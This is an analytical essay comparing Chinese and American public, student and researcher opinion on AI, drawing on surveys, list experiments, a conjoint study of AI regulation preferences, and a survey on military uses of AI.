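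Some of the Chinese enthusiasm may be a habit of giving high scores. Edelman asked people how far they trusted various groups to tell the truth about generative AI. Chinese trust was between 80 and 88 per cent for all 11 groups, with online influencers (84) ahead of the head of the respondent's own company (83). American trust ranged from 71 per cent for friends and family to 27 per cent for influencers. The Chinese scores vary so little that respondents were probably not thinking hard about each group.

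For the last three rows of the table, people had to choose between a hopeful prediction and a gloomy one, so a habit of agreeing wouldn't favour either answer. The gap between the countries is still about 30 to 40 points on these questions. This means the habit may inflate the Chinese scores but can't explain most of the difference.

### Growth, government and the news

One common explanation for Chinese optimism about AI is that new technology has been good to most people in China within living memory. The country had no high-speed railway in 2003 and about 50,000 kilometres of it in 2025, and many people went straight from cash to paying by phone. Edelman's October poll fits this explanation fairly well. In the United States, 40 per cent of people under 35 trusted AI, compared with 23 per cent of those 55 and over. In China the figures were 88 and 86 per cent. The gap between the countries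 is therefore wider in the older group, whose Chinese members are old enough to remember a much poorer China.

Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand have also grown quickly and are also optimistic about AI. India has grown quickly too, but Stanford HAI reports that nervousness about AI rose by 14 points there between 2024 and 2025, more than in any other country in the survey.

Trust in government may also help explain why people in China worry less about AI than Americans do. *Zakaj Kitajsko manj skrbi distopija umetne inteligence kot ZDA?*, a Slovenian news site's retelling of a CNN report, cites an Edelman survey in which 86 per cent of Chinese respondents trusted their government to do what is right, against 39 per cent of Americans. It also quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, who thinks people in China firmly believe that the state would step in if anything went badly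 wrong.

They have some recent grounds for believing this. *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, describes an April 2026 ruling by a Hangzhou court in favour of a worker whose employer had given his quality checks to AI. The company assigned him a new post, cut his monthly pay from 25,000 to 15,000 yuan, and fired him when he refused the post. The court held that AI being cheaper does not by itself justify a dismissal, and he won more than 260,000 yuan.

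Across countries, trust in the regulator and optimism about AI tend to go together. In the Ipsos survey, Singapore and Indonesia had the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI, at 81 and 76 per cent, and the United States had the least, at 31. But China is missing from that chart. The case that trust explains optimism in China relies instead on a general question about trusting the government, and people there have more reason to hide their views on that than on almost anything else.

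State media promote AI. Bob Chen, an investor who spoke to ChinaTalk, said China had convinced its people to see AI as a point of pride, especially after DeepSeek's success. But propaganda does not always work. In January 2026 state media remade "New Boy", a 1999 pop song that celebrated Windows 98, as "New Bot", and Asterisk reports that the remake flopped.

Chinese audiences also hear bad news about AI. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Cognition and Empowerment*, compared two surveys of city residents by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body. In 2023 the most widely followed AI story, which 49 per cent of respondents had followed, was about criminals using AI for telephone fraud. So a lack of alarming news cannot fully explain how people feel about AI, though the surveys do not show how they would feel if the press were free.

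### Using AI every day

People in China use AI more than Americans do. A Morgan Stanley survey, also cited in the Slovenian article, found that 80 per cent of Chinese respondents used it at least once a week, against 54 per cent of Americans. In Edelman's poll, 60 per cent of Chinese employees and 37 per cent of American employees used it weekly at work. Using AI could well make people more enthusiastic about it, but people who already like AI also use it more, and a single survey can't separate the two effects.

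A comparison over time is more useful here, and it counts against the explanation. Yang and Zhang found that contact with every type of AI product they tracked rose between 2019 and 2023. Over the same years, optimism about AI fell, and agreement with "I worry about AI harms" rose by nearly 10 points on a 100-point scale. But these products were mostly facial recognition and smart-home devices, and people may like a useful chatbot more than a camera at the office door. Ipsos found that the share of Chinese respondents who see more benefits than drawbacks rose by nine points between 2022 and 2025, when chatbots were spreading.

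### The last bus

*China's Last Bus* argues instead that much of what looks like optimism is fear of being left behind. Its argument begins with the late 1990s, when the state closed, merged or shrank thousands of its enterprises under the slogan "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". More than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. In Tiexi, an industrial district of the north-eastern city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers were laid off.

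Besides their wages, these workers lost the housing, medical care, pensions and childcare that their employer, the *danwei* or work unit, had provided. The government set up re-employment centres and gave tax breaks to firms that hired laid-off workers, but the money was often too little or never arrived. Meanwhile the same reforms made other families rich, and the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001.

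According to the essay, people concluded that change on this scale cannot be stopped and that those who fail to adapt have themselves to blame. Officials encouraged this view by describing reform as historically inevitable. The anthropologist Xiang Biao called the result a "last bus" mentality, in which every opportunity looks like the final one. People rushed to learn English around 2000 and coding in the late 2010s. In 2023 more than 250,000 paid for basic AI courses. In 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, despite state warnings about its security.

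Someone in this frame of mind could honestly tell Ipsos that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, and mean that missing out on it would be ruinous. The essay criticises the surveys for recording the same answer from this person and a real enthusiast. It accepts that some of the enthusiasm is real, particularly among people who did well out of the 1990s.

Surveys support this more strongly than the history alone does. Edelman asked people whether generative AI was "being forced upon me whether I want it or not". Among those who trust AI, 85 per cent agreed in China and 48 per cent in the United States. In the Academy's surveys, anxiety about failing to keep up with technology rose between 2019 and 2023, and was greatest among people over 35 and those without degrees. In a 2025 survey of more than 3,000 Chinese internet users by Tencent's research institute, cited by ChinaTalk, nearly 80 per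 cent worried that AI would devalue their skills. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported the same year that about 72 per cent of its young respondents worried about good jobs and the impact of AI.

Other results suggest less worry. Fewer than half of Chinese respondents told Ipsos that AI products made them nervous, against 52 per cent worldwide. When Edelman made people choose between answers, only 26 per cent in China expected people like them to be left behind, half the American share. The finding that 85 per cent feel AI is forced on them may also be partly due to respondents' habit of agreeing with survey statements.

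The two sets of answers are compatible. Edelman asked for a prediction, and a person who fears being left behind by AI may still expect to keep up, especially after paying for a course and installing the software. On this reading, fear drives people to use AI, and using it makes them confident.

The link to the 1990s is the weakest part of the argument. If the layoffs formed these attitudes, people in the north-east, or from families that lost work, should answer differently from people in the south. The essay makes no such comparison, and many of today's most anxious workers were small children at the time. Slower growth and a poor job market for graduates could produce the same anxiety in people with no memory of the layoffs.

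Whatever its origin, fatalism would affect how people answer questions about the pace of AI. Americans who want to slow AI down believe that someone could, but a person who thinks the technology will come regardless has no reason to ask for a slowdown. A pollster could easily misread that as support.

### Who answers the surveys

The international polls are conducted online. Edelman warns that such samples lean young, urban and affluent in countries where fewer people are online, but its own figures put internet use in China at 92 per cent, almost the same as in the United States. The larger problem is that people who sign up to answer surveys are unusual even among internet users. Stanford HAI cautions that the KPMG study may over-represent younger, urban and educated people in emerging economies. It also notes that the study found very high use of AI at work in those countries, whereas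 data on whole populations show that richer countries use AI more.

Chinese surveys also have gaps. The Academy's survey covered only adult internet users in cities of at least prefecture level, which have about 560 million inhabitants. It left out villages and small towns, where hundreds of millions of people live. The Academy chose 20 cities and filled quotas to match their populations, collecting 4,000 valid responses in 2019 and 5,000 in 2023.

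It is hard to say which way this skews the results. ChinaTalk estimates that about 72 per cent of Chinese workers do physical jobs, against 47 per cent of Americans. Online samples probably over-represent office workers, who have the most use for AI and also the most to fear from it. Poorer respondents were more pessimistic in Edelman's poll, where 36 per cent of the poorest quarter of Chinese respondents expected to be left behind, compared with 21 per cent of the richest quarter.

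Yet the richest quarter of Americans were even gloomier, at 47 per cent, so giving poor respondents more weight would narrow the gap but not close it. The KPMG researchers also found that differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education. Neither check covers people who never join a survey panel, so the Chinese percentages are best read as describing people in China who are online and mostly urban.

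### Counting opinions that people hide

A *list experiment* lets pollsters measure a risky opinion without asking anyone to reveal it. Suppose a pollster wants to know how many people think their government is developing AI too fast, and randomly divides 1,000 people into two groups of 500. The first group reads three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and each person reports only how many they agree with. The average is 1.5. The second group does the same with those three statements plus "The government is developing AI too fast", and its average is 1.8.

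Because the groups differ only by chance, the fourth statement accounts for the extra 0.3, so about 30 per cent of people agree with it. Nobody can tell which people agree, since an answer of "two" could mean any two statements. If only 10 per cent of a similar group agree when the pollster asks directly, about 20 per cent of people are hiding their view.

The method has drawbacks. Someone for whom all four statements are true reveals the sensitive answer by answering "four". People may also count less carefully when the list is longer, which would lower the estimate for reasons unrelated to fear. The estimate is also imprecise. With groups of 500, the margin of error in this example would be about 11 points, so the true share could be from roughly 19 to 41 per cent.

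Researchers have used list experiments in China to measure support for the regime. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, ran four of them in an online survey. Direct questions produced 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points more support than the lists, depending on the measure. In Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, more than 90 per cent of respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but the list experiments estimated support at between 50 and 70 per cent.

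### Whether AI is a dangerous subject

Worrying about AI is much safer in China than opposing the Party. A worker who tells a pollster that AI may take his job is saying something he could read in the *People's Daily*. The state-run Academy of Social Sciences published evidence that optimism was falling and fear of unemployment was spreading. According to ChinaTalk, Xinhua once likened opponents of self-driving cars to people who smashed knitting machines, but official outlets later treated anxiety about automation as a real problem for the government to solve.

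Answers about AI products and jobs are therefore probably less distorted than answers about the Party. If self-censorship inflated the Chinese figures by 26.5 points, the top of Robinson and Tannenberg's range, the share who see more benefits than drawbacks would be about 59 per cent rather than just over 85, and trust in AI would be about 60 per cent rather than 87. Both would still be well above the American figures. Bringing the first figure down to the American level would take a distortion of about 40 points, roughly the largest gap that Carter and colleagues found.

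Questions about what the state should do are riskier. Edelman asked people in the other four countries whether they trusted government leaders and regulators to tell the truth about generative AI, but left both questions out in China, presumably because of the political risk. Leading the world in AI is official policy, so a respondent who says that China should slow down, or need not lead, is disagreeing with the government. Respondents are therefore likely to censor themselves most on the questions that would show whether the public wants to race.

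### The questions that are missing

Nobody seems to have published a nationally representative survey, like the American polls by RAND, Pew or Gallup, that asks Chinese adults whether their country should lead the world in AI or what they would give up for it. There also seems to be none that asks about losing control of AI, slowing its development or cooperating with the United States.

The Academy's surveys came closest to measuring views on national leadership. Agreement that China's AI was in the world's top tier fell from about 70 points out of 100 in 2019 to about 60 in 2023, while agreement that it could not match America's rose. Yang and Zhang attribute the change to American products such as ChatGPT. The 2023 survey suggests that Chinese city residents were no surer of their country's lead than Americans are of theirs, but it does not show whether this bothered them. It was also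 conducted before DeepSeek's success, so opinion may have changed since.

Other surveys have different limitations. Ipsos, in a survey for Google, asked people whether advancing science and medicine through AI mattered more than protecting industries through regulation, but the published results cover 21 countries, not including China. In a poll by China's state broadcaster, CGTN (2026), 87.5 per cent of respondents favoured international cooperation to spread the benefits of AI, but they were internet users from around the world. A survey of students at Tsinghua and Peking universities covers only a small elite. A seven-country conjoint experiment comes closer to measuring what people would trade away.

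Optimism about AI does not show that people want to race. Americans are among the least optimistic people in these surveys, yet most want their country to lead. RAND found that Americans who know AI better care more about leading in it, so the two attitudes may be connected in China as well, but nobody has tested that. In the Ipsos survey, 78 per cent of Chinese respondents expected AI to save them time. People who like AI for that reason may not care which country builds the best model, and people who learn new tools for fear of losing their jobs might be relieved if development slowed.

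## The same questions put to both publics

Between December 2025 and March 2026, two academic teams each asked Chinese and American adults the same questions in translation. This removes one of the main difficulties in comparing the two publics, which is that their answers may differ only because pollsters asked them about different things. One team made people choose between AI rules that would promote safety and rules that would promote innovation. The other asked how appropriate it was for the military to use AI for tasks ranging from reading satellite images to destroying enemy units with no human involved.

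### How the choice experiment worked

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a conjoint experiment in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. The survey company Dynata ran it online in December 2025 with 14,239 adults, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States.

Respondents saw two proposals for regulating AI side by side and picked the one they preferred. The proposals could differ in their purpose (strengthening people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI), in who would write the rules (government authorities or technology firms), and in whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. A computer drew these features at random for each pair.

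Everyone made nine choices about AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. A short text before each set gave arguments for and against the technology. The one on warfare mentioned battlefield advantages, but also concerns about human responsibility, arms races and the laws of war.

Someone who likes a government-run safety regime might like it because the government runs it or because its purpose is safety. But across thousands of random pairs of proposals, the safety proposals had the same mix of other features as the innovation proposals. If people chose the safety proposals more often, the purpose must be the reason.

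Lundgren and Tallberg report each feature's *marginal mean*, which is the share of proposals with that feature that respondents chose. Respondents always picked one of two proposals, so half of all proposals were chosen, and a feature with a marginal mean of 50 per cent made no difference. Across the seven countries, the marginal mean was about 56 per cent for safety and 44 per cent for innovation. This gap of about 12 percentage points was roughly four times the gap for either of the other features.

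The gap understates how often people preferred safety when they had to choose. In about 43 per cent of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose. One of the two won whatever the respondent thought about safety, so these pairs always produce a share of 50 per cent and pull the marginal mean towards the middle. Lundgren and Tallberg do not correct for this, but their design allows a simple calculation. If *s* is the percentage who chose safety when the two purposes differed, then:

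0.43 × 50 + 0.57 × *s* = 56

This gives an *s* of about 60, meaning that when one proposal was for safety and the other for innovation, respondents chose safety about 60 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives about 65 per cent for safety in the United States and 51 per cent in China.

The American figure is well below the 80 per cent who chose safety rules in Gallup's poll. Gallup's respondents had only one thing to decide, while these respondents also had to consider who would make the rules and where they would apply. Some also did not read closely. Only 57 per cent of the Americans passed a demanding attention test, and random answers push every result towards 50 per cent.

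### What each public preferred

The table shows how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a proposal, in percentage points.

| Change to the proposal | China | United States | All seven countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instead of innovation | +1.3 | +16.8 | +12.5 |
| Government instead of technology firms | +10.5 | +2.8 | +2.9 |
| International instead of national | −4.0 | +0.4 | +2.9 |

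Americans clearly preferred safety, though by less than the British (22 points) or the Germans (21). China had the smallest effect of the seven countries, and it was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.072). If the Chinese public had no preference, chance would still produce a gap this large about 7 times in 100, and researchers usually want fewer than 5. India's 3-point effect also narrowly missed statistical significance.

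The Chinese result does cross the threshold when analysed without survey weights, the adjustments that make a sample resemble the population. But this matters little, because the estimate's margin of error is only about 1.4 points either way. The true Chinese preference for safety is therefore probably no more than 3 points, far below the American one.

In China, 69 per cent of respondents passed the attention test, a higher share than in the United States, so carelessness doesn't explain the small effect. Chinese respondents also tended to give high scores when they rated the proposals one by one, but that habit can't affect a choice between two proposals, so it doesn't explain the effect either.

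An even split is harder to interpret than a lopsided one. Most Chinese respondents may value safety and innovation about equally, or one large group may want safety while another wants innovation, and the marginal mean would be the same either way. The difference matters politically because a government can satisfy people who want some of each more easily than it can satisfy two opposed groups.

Despite the split, Chinese respondents supported regulation. Asked whether AI requires regulation, they averaged 5.59 on a scale from 1 to 7, the highest of any country, compared with 5.40 for Americans. Some of that lead probably comes from who answered and how they see AI, since the two countries are level once Lundgren and Tallberg adjust for age, education, income and attitudes. Every proposal was for some kind of regulation, so people who chose innovation were not rejecting regulation.

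Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put more weight on growth because both countries have large AI sectors and are at an earlier stage of development. Perceived risk may also matter, as Chinese respondents were the most likely to see AI as an opportunity. Across the whole sample, people leaned more towards safety if they saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or expected it to harm them personally. Whether they were politically left or right made no difference.

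Lundgren and Tallberg report the effect of worry only for all seven countries together, so it is unclear whether worried people in China want safety as much as worried Americans do. If they do, the Chinese public is balanced between safety and innovation mainly because fewer people are worried, and a serious accident could move it towards safety. Lundgren and Tallberg note that opinion on nuclear power has shifted in this way after prominent events. If worried people in China still want innovation, an accident would change public opinion less.

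### Who should make the rules, and where

Both publics preferred rules made by government to rules made by companies, but the Chinese preference was almost four times as strong. The American preference was weak even though three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in AI company leaders. Americans also have little faith in their government's ability to regulate AI, so many were choosing between two institutions they distrust. Across the seven countries, people with more confidence in their own government preferred government rules more strongly.

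Chinese respondents preferred national over international AI rules by 4 points, and Americans had no clear preference. Respondents in each of the other five countries preferred international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg connect this to China and the United States being the leading AI powers, since citizens of a country that is ahead may see less to gain from rules made with others. This is plausible, but it is based on only two countries, which also differ from the other five in many other ways.

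The difference matters most in warfare, where a national rule does not restrain the other side's weapons. Across all seven countries, respondents preferred international rules by 5 points in warfare, compared with about 2 in the workplace and in policing. Chinese respondents strongly preferred national regulation in warfare too, while Americans again showed no significant preference. Safety also had its largest effect in warfare, at 13.7 points across the whole sample, but the Chinese preference for it was weak in all three domains.

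China already has national rules written by the government, so self-censorship may have strengthened both preferences among Chinese respondents. The design protects respondents a little, because each proposal has several features and nobody can tell from one choice which feature decided it. Some respondents may also prefer what they know.

Adding the three effects together gives an estimate of how often people would prefer a whole proposal to a randomly chosen alternative. Safety rules made nationally by the government would win about 58 per cent of the time in China and 60 per cent in the United States. If the purpose changes to innovation, the Chinese figure hardly moves, at 57 per cent, while the American one falls to 43. Both publics therefore favour national safety rules made by government, but they differ on whether rules for innovation would be as good.

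Lundgren and Tallberg consider current American policy closest to national rules that are written by technology firms and favour innovation. Americans liked this combination least of the eight combinations, choosing it about 40 per cent of the time.

### Richer and more educated respondents

People with more education, money and professional standing leaned less towards safety. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 respondents who had high education, high income and a managerial or professional job with 6,446 who had none of the three. The first group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points smaller, and its preference for government over firms was 8.6 points larger. The groups did not differ significantly on national and international rules.

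The first group, which Lundgren and Tallberg call "elite", consists of well-off professionals and managers, few of whom are likely to have any say over AI policy. The comparison also pools all seven countries, which may create some of the gap. The survey classed 35 per cent of Chinese and 48 per cent of Indian respondents as having high incomes, but only 13 per cent of Americans. The "elite" group therefore probably contains many people from the two countries where safety mattered least to respondents. Chinese respondents also had the strongest preference for government rules, the other view that sets the "elite" group apart.

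Without separate results for each country, it is unclear whether Chinese engineers and shop assistants differ as the pooled figures suggest. The analysis was also exploratory, meaning that Lundgren and Tallberg had not committed to it before collecting the data. The pooled gap is a reason to look for a similar one among people who do influence AI policy, but it is weak evidence that one exists in either country.

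### Six military uses of AI

The second study, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), covers a part of the competition where falling behind could be dangerous. It surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Ipsos collected the answers from online panels of adult internet users between 28 January and 2 March 2026.

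Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three directly involve killing and three do not. Within each set of three, the AI's role in the decision grows from supplying information, to recommending an action to a human, to acting by itself.

| Military use of AI | Lethal? | Role of the AI | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
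| Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | No | Informs | 5.50 | 5.22 |
| Recommend safe evacuation routes | No | Recommends | 5.47 | 5.15 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | No | Acts | 5.52 | 4.99 |
| Identify possible targets for air strikes | Yes | Informs | 5.41 | 4.85 |
| Suggest attack options during combat | Yes | Recommends | 5.40 | 4.83 |
| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention | Yes | Acts | 4.98 | 4.31 |

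On average, both publics rated every military use of AI above the midpoint of 4, which suggests that most people in both countries would tolerate its use in choosing targets. Americans gave lower ratings for every use, and the gap grows from 0.28 points for satellite images to 0.67 for the system that kills on its own.

That last use got the lowest rating in all nine countries. Ratings dropped most when an AI system both killed and acted without a human, by 0.42 points in China and 0.52 in the United States compared with a system that only suggests attacks. Automation alone can't explain the drop, because Chinese respondents rated the jamming drones as highly as anything else on the list and Americans marked them down only slightly. Lethality alone can't explain it either, because people in both countries accepted AI that picks targets or suggests attacks.

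Jungherr and colleagues think people want a human to make life-and-death judgements and answer for mistakes. To test this, they asked separately about moral objections to autonomous weapons. People with stronger objections were no less favourable to the six uses overall, but were clearly less favourable to the fully autonomous lethal one. The moral objection therefore applies mainly to weapons that kill without human control. A campaign against "killer robots" could draw on it in either country, but would probably do little to turn people against AI that reads satellite images or suggests targets.

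People also set the objection aside more readily than their general statements suggest. Average agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control was 6.05 out of 7 among Americans and 5.49 among Chinese respondents. Yet both publics rated a system that does exactly this above the midpoint. As with an importance question, people can agree with the principle without giving anything up, whereas the description of the weapon made them consider what it would do for their own side.

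It also called the weapon a "defense system", which probably raised its ratings. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes a 2015 American experiment that varied the wording. Support for autonomous weapons was 61 per cent when they were described as protecting American soldiers and working better than the alternatives, but 41 per cent when they were described as being for attack and working no better. The American rating of 4.31 might therefore have fallen below the midpoint if the question had been about an offensive weapon.

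Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on human control was about nuclear weapons, which none of the six uses involves. But the results suggest that neither government would face much public resistance if it extended the principle of human control to other weapons, at least as long as the rule did not seem to leave its own soldiers less protected.

### How far the averages can be compared

Comparing the two publics' support for military AI requires *measurement invariance*, which means that a set of questions measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. Without it, the higher Chinese figures in the table may not mean that the Chinese public supports military AI more than the American public does.

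If people in one country tend to choose higher numbers for the same opinion, comparing survey answers between countries is like comparing temperatures in two cities when one city's thermometer always reads two degrees too high. Both thermometers still rise by one degree for every degree of warming, so researchers could use them to study whether people in each city buy more ice cream on hot days and to compare the strength of the effect, but not to tell which city is hotter.

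Jungherr and colleagues tested for this with a statistical model in which the answers on all six uses reflect one underlying attitude. They required more and more of the model to be the same in every country and checked how much worse it fitted the data, treating a drop of more than 0.010 on a standard fit index as too much. Fit fell by only 0.002 when a one-point change had to mean the same everywhere, but by 0.015 when the starting points had to be the same as well. The same overall score on the six uses can therefore reflect different attitudes in different countries, even though a one-point change means about the same in each.

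A model with separate attitudes to lethal and non-lethal uses did slightly better. Its score fell by 0.009 on the same test, just within the limit. It is therefore safe to compare how strongly attitudes correlate in China and the United States. Separate averages for lethal and non-lethal uses can be compared with caution, but the overall averages, 5.39 in China and 4.88 in the United States, are only a rough guide.

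On the safer comparison, the Chinese average is about 0.4 points higher for non-lethal uses and 0.6 points higher for lethal ones. The true gaps may be larger. For any given use, about a fifth of Americans gave no rating, compared with less than a tenth of Chinese respondents. Most of those who rated none of the six uses answered "cannot assess". Across the nine countries, people who rated none of the uses saw fewer benefits in AI and objected more to autonomous weapons. If these people had given ratings, the American averages would probably have been lower.

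However, nationality explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in support for military AI. The rest was between people in the same country, so a Chinese and an American respondent picked at random could easily differ in the opposite direction from their countries' averages.

### Fear of AI and support for military AI

Respondents to the survey also answered questions about AI in general, the use of force and the behaviour of other countries. All these results are averages on scales from 1 to 7.

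| Statement or subject | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of AI for society (average of four statements) | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| AI is likely to cause widespread unemployment | 4.67 | 5.23 |
| We risk losing control over our lives as AI takes over decisions | 4.20 | 5.27 |
| Unchecked AI development could threaten humanity's existence | 4.89 | 5.59 |
| War is sometimes necessary to protect one's country's interests | 5.54 | 5.04 |
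| International rules and cooperation help to secure peace | 5.81 | 5.38 |
| Trust in the rival (the US or China) to behave responsibly | 3.22 | 2.90 |

These are the closest available figures on how the Chinese public sees the loss of control, though the statement covers only people passively handing over decisions. Chinese respondents scored barely above the midpoint on it, more than a point below Americans. Their tendency to give high scores probably doesn't explain the gap, since it would make the gap smaller. But on average they did agree that unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence, so the Chinese public is optimistic about AI while also having some fear of its worst outcome.

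Chinese respondents expressed more faith in international cooperation than Americans did, so their preference for national AI rules doesn't seem to come from a general dislike of it. They may think that international rules keep the peace but that AI is too valuable to put under them. Or they may have given the respectable answer to a broad question and a more considered one when they had to choose.

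Jungherr and colleagues found that, among people alike in the other attitudes measured, those who saw AI as riskier were more willing to let the military use it, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support for military AI, compared with 0.17 points for readiness to accept military force and 0.45 points for perceived benefits.

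One proposed explanation is the *security dilemma*, in which each state arms because it fears the other's weapons, and both end up less safe. A person who thinks AI is dangerous and expects other countries to use it may conclude that their own military needs it too. The other proposed explanation is that people who see great risks in AI also see it as powerful, and therefore useful to an army. Because the survey measured everything at one time, it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

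Some respondents' habit of giving high scores could also produce this pattern. Someone who tends to pick 6 or 7 will appear both more worried about AI and more favourable to its military use. Confidence in the international order also went with more support for military AI, again by 0.10 points and again contrary to what Jungherr and colleagues expected. The same habit would explain this result too, although the Ipsos checks removed people who gave the same answer to everything.

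Jungherr and colleagues found no clear link between Americans' distrust of China and their support for military AI, or between Chinese people's distrust of the United States and theirs. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, distrust of Russia was linked to more support. If the security dilemma were the main reason for supporting military AI, one might expect a similar link in the United States and China, so its absence counts against the simplest version of that argument. It isn't decisive, because the question was whether a country behaves responsibly, and a person could consider China irresponsible without expecting it to win with AI weapons.

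In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people who thought AI risky leaned towards safety, while in the military survey such people were more willing to let armies use it. Both findings can be true of the same person, who may want strict rules for AI and also want their own country's forces to have it. A poll could find this person cautious or in favour of racing, depending on whether it asked about regulation or defence.

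### What neither study asked

Neither survey mentioned what the rival country would do. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about innovation, which a country can pursue without trying to beat anyone, and about international rules, without specifying which countries would join. Americans could choose safety without accepting that China would pull ahead. Chinese respondents who chose innovation may have been thinking of better hospitals or higher wages rather than overtaking the United States.

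The questions about the six military uses have the same problem. People rated how appropriate each use was for their own side without being told whether the enemy had the same systems. Someone who gave autonomous weapons a 3 might give them a 6 if the other side already had them, or might accept a ban if both sides would keep to it. The surveys also had no questions about the speed of development, so they cannot show whether either public would support a slowdown or how long a delay it would accept.

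A conjoint experiment could test this by also varying whether, in each proposal, the other country had adopted the same rule, refused it, or signed it but might be cheating. If Chinese and American respondents both chose safety when the rival joined and innovation when it refused, the two publics would want much the same thing, and their disagreement would be about whom to trust. If Chinese respondents were still evenly split when the United States slowed down, an agreement between the governments would do less to reconcile the two publics' preferences.

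## What scientists, students and security scholars think

Evidence of what scientists and scholars think comes from surveys and from collections of public statements. Surveys count everyone who answers, including people who aren't worried, while collections include only people who chose to speak, and often only those who said what the collector was looking for. This difference matters most for China, where well-known scientists have publicly warned of catastrophe but surveys have found much less worry.

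### Students at two Chinese universities

In April 2024, 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities answered questions about the risks of AI. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, describe these as China's two leading universities and say many of their graduates will be influential. The students answered through online platforms open only to current students and were paid 3 to 20 yuan.

Eighty per cent of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7 per cent disagreed. Forty-three per cent opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, while 35 per cent supported one. Only 17 per cent thought that AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 64 per cent did not. When the students ranked possible causes of human extinction, AI with the wrong goals came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics.

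The survey's published summary contains two misprints. It puts support for government regulation at 31 per cent, but the detailed results give 85.3 per cent. The higher figure must be right, because 6 per cent disagreed and just under 9 per cent were neutral or unsure. The summary also says that 7 per cent thought AI would not be safe without US–China cooperation, but the detailed results give 60.7 per cent. The first digits of both figures seem to be missing from the summary.

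Sixty-one per cent of the students disagreed that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", though a few of them probably expect AI to be unsafe whatever the two countries do. Some may also have given the answer they thought the Chinese government preferred, since they had to provide their WeChat IDs to be paid. But 27 per cent ranked surveillance and loss of privacy as the most worrying risk of AI, more than chose any other risk, and they are unlikely to have picked that answer to please the authorities.

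Corvino and Li contrast these students with American adults, 51 to 61 per cent of whom supported a pause in 2023 polls. But part of that gap may come from comparing elite students with a whole population. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. In one of the 2023 polls, American adults ranked AI last among extinction threats, as the Chinese students did.

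### Chinese reactions to the pause letter

The students' question about a pause came from a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, 2023) reports reactions from 566 people across China, which researchers in Beijing gathered within a week of the letter's publication.

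Opinion split almost evenly. Some 27 per cent supported the pause and another 6 per cent wanted to pause research on all large models, while 31 per cent were opposed and 30 per cent thought a pause would have no effect. Opposition was higher, at 46 per cent, among people who worked on large models, though the percentages suggest there were only about 70 of them. Of all respondents, 91 per cent said every large model used in public services should have to follow a framework for ethics, safety and governance, as did 81 per cent of those who worked on large models. That question included no trade-off, so people who opposed the pause could easily say yes.

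Opponents of the pause argued that large models did more good than harm, that governance could advance alongside development, or that nobody could really enforce a worldwide pause. Others thought the models were overrated, so the fears were pointless. The Center does not list falling behind the United States among the reasons. This may be because the companies closest to building a model more powerful than GPT-4 in April 2023 were American, so a pause would have slowed China's rival first.

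The sample was not representative, since 92 per cent had already heard of "giant AI models". The study's lead author, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had also taken a side by signing the pause letter, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by MIRI, an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence. Both Chinese surveys are also out of date, because they were done before DeepSeek's success in January 2025, after which a worldwide pause would have hurt Chinese companies more.

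### Researchers educated in China and in America

A 2016 international survey asked AI researchers how long it would be until machines could outperform human workers at every task. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median answer of 28 years among those who took their first degree in China and 76 years among those who took theirs in the United States. People who expect such machines within their careers have more reason than others to want to build them first, and also more reason to fear them.

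A later survey in the same series, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), found signs of both attitudes, though its results cover Asia as a whole and not China alone. Researchers educated in Asia put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10 per cent, against 5 per cent for those educated in North America, but they also thought an extremely good outcome more likely. The difference on extinction is small, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and 5 and 10 are adjacent round numbers.

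In 2019, 524 machine-learning researchers rated, on a scale from 0 to 3, how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 problems over the next decade. They ranked the risks of US–China competition last, at 1.8, while the American public rated them 2.5 (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the researchers may have considered the risks real but doubted that companies and governments could manage them.

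| What researchers judged | Educated in China or Asia | Educated in the US or North America |
|---|---|---|
| Years until machines outperform workers at every task (2016, median) | 28 (China) | 76 (US) |
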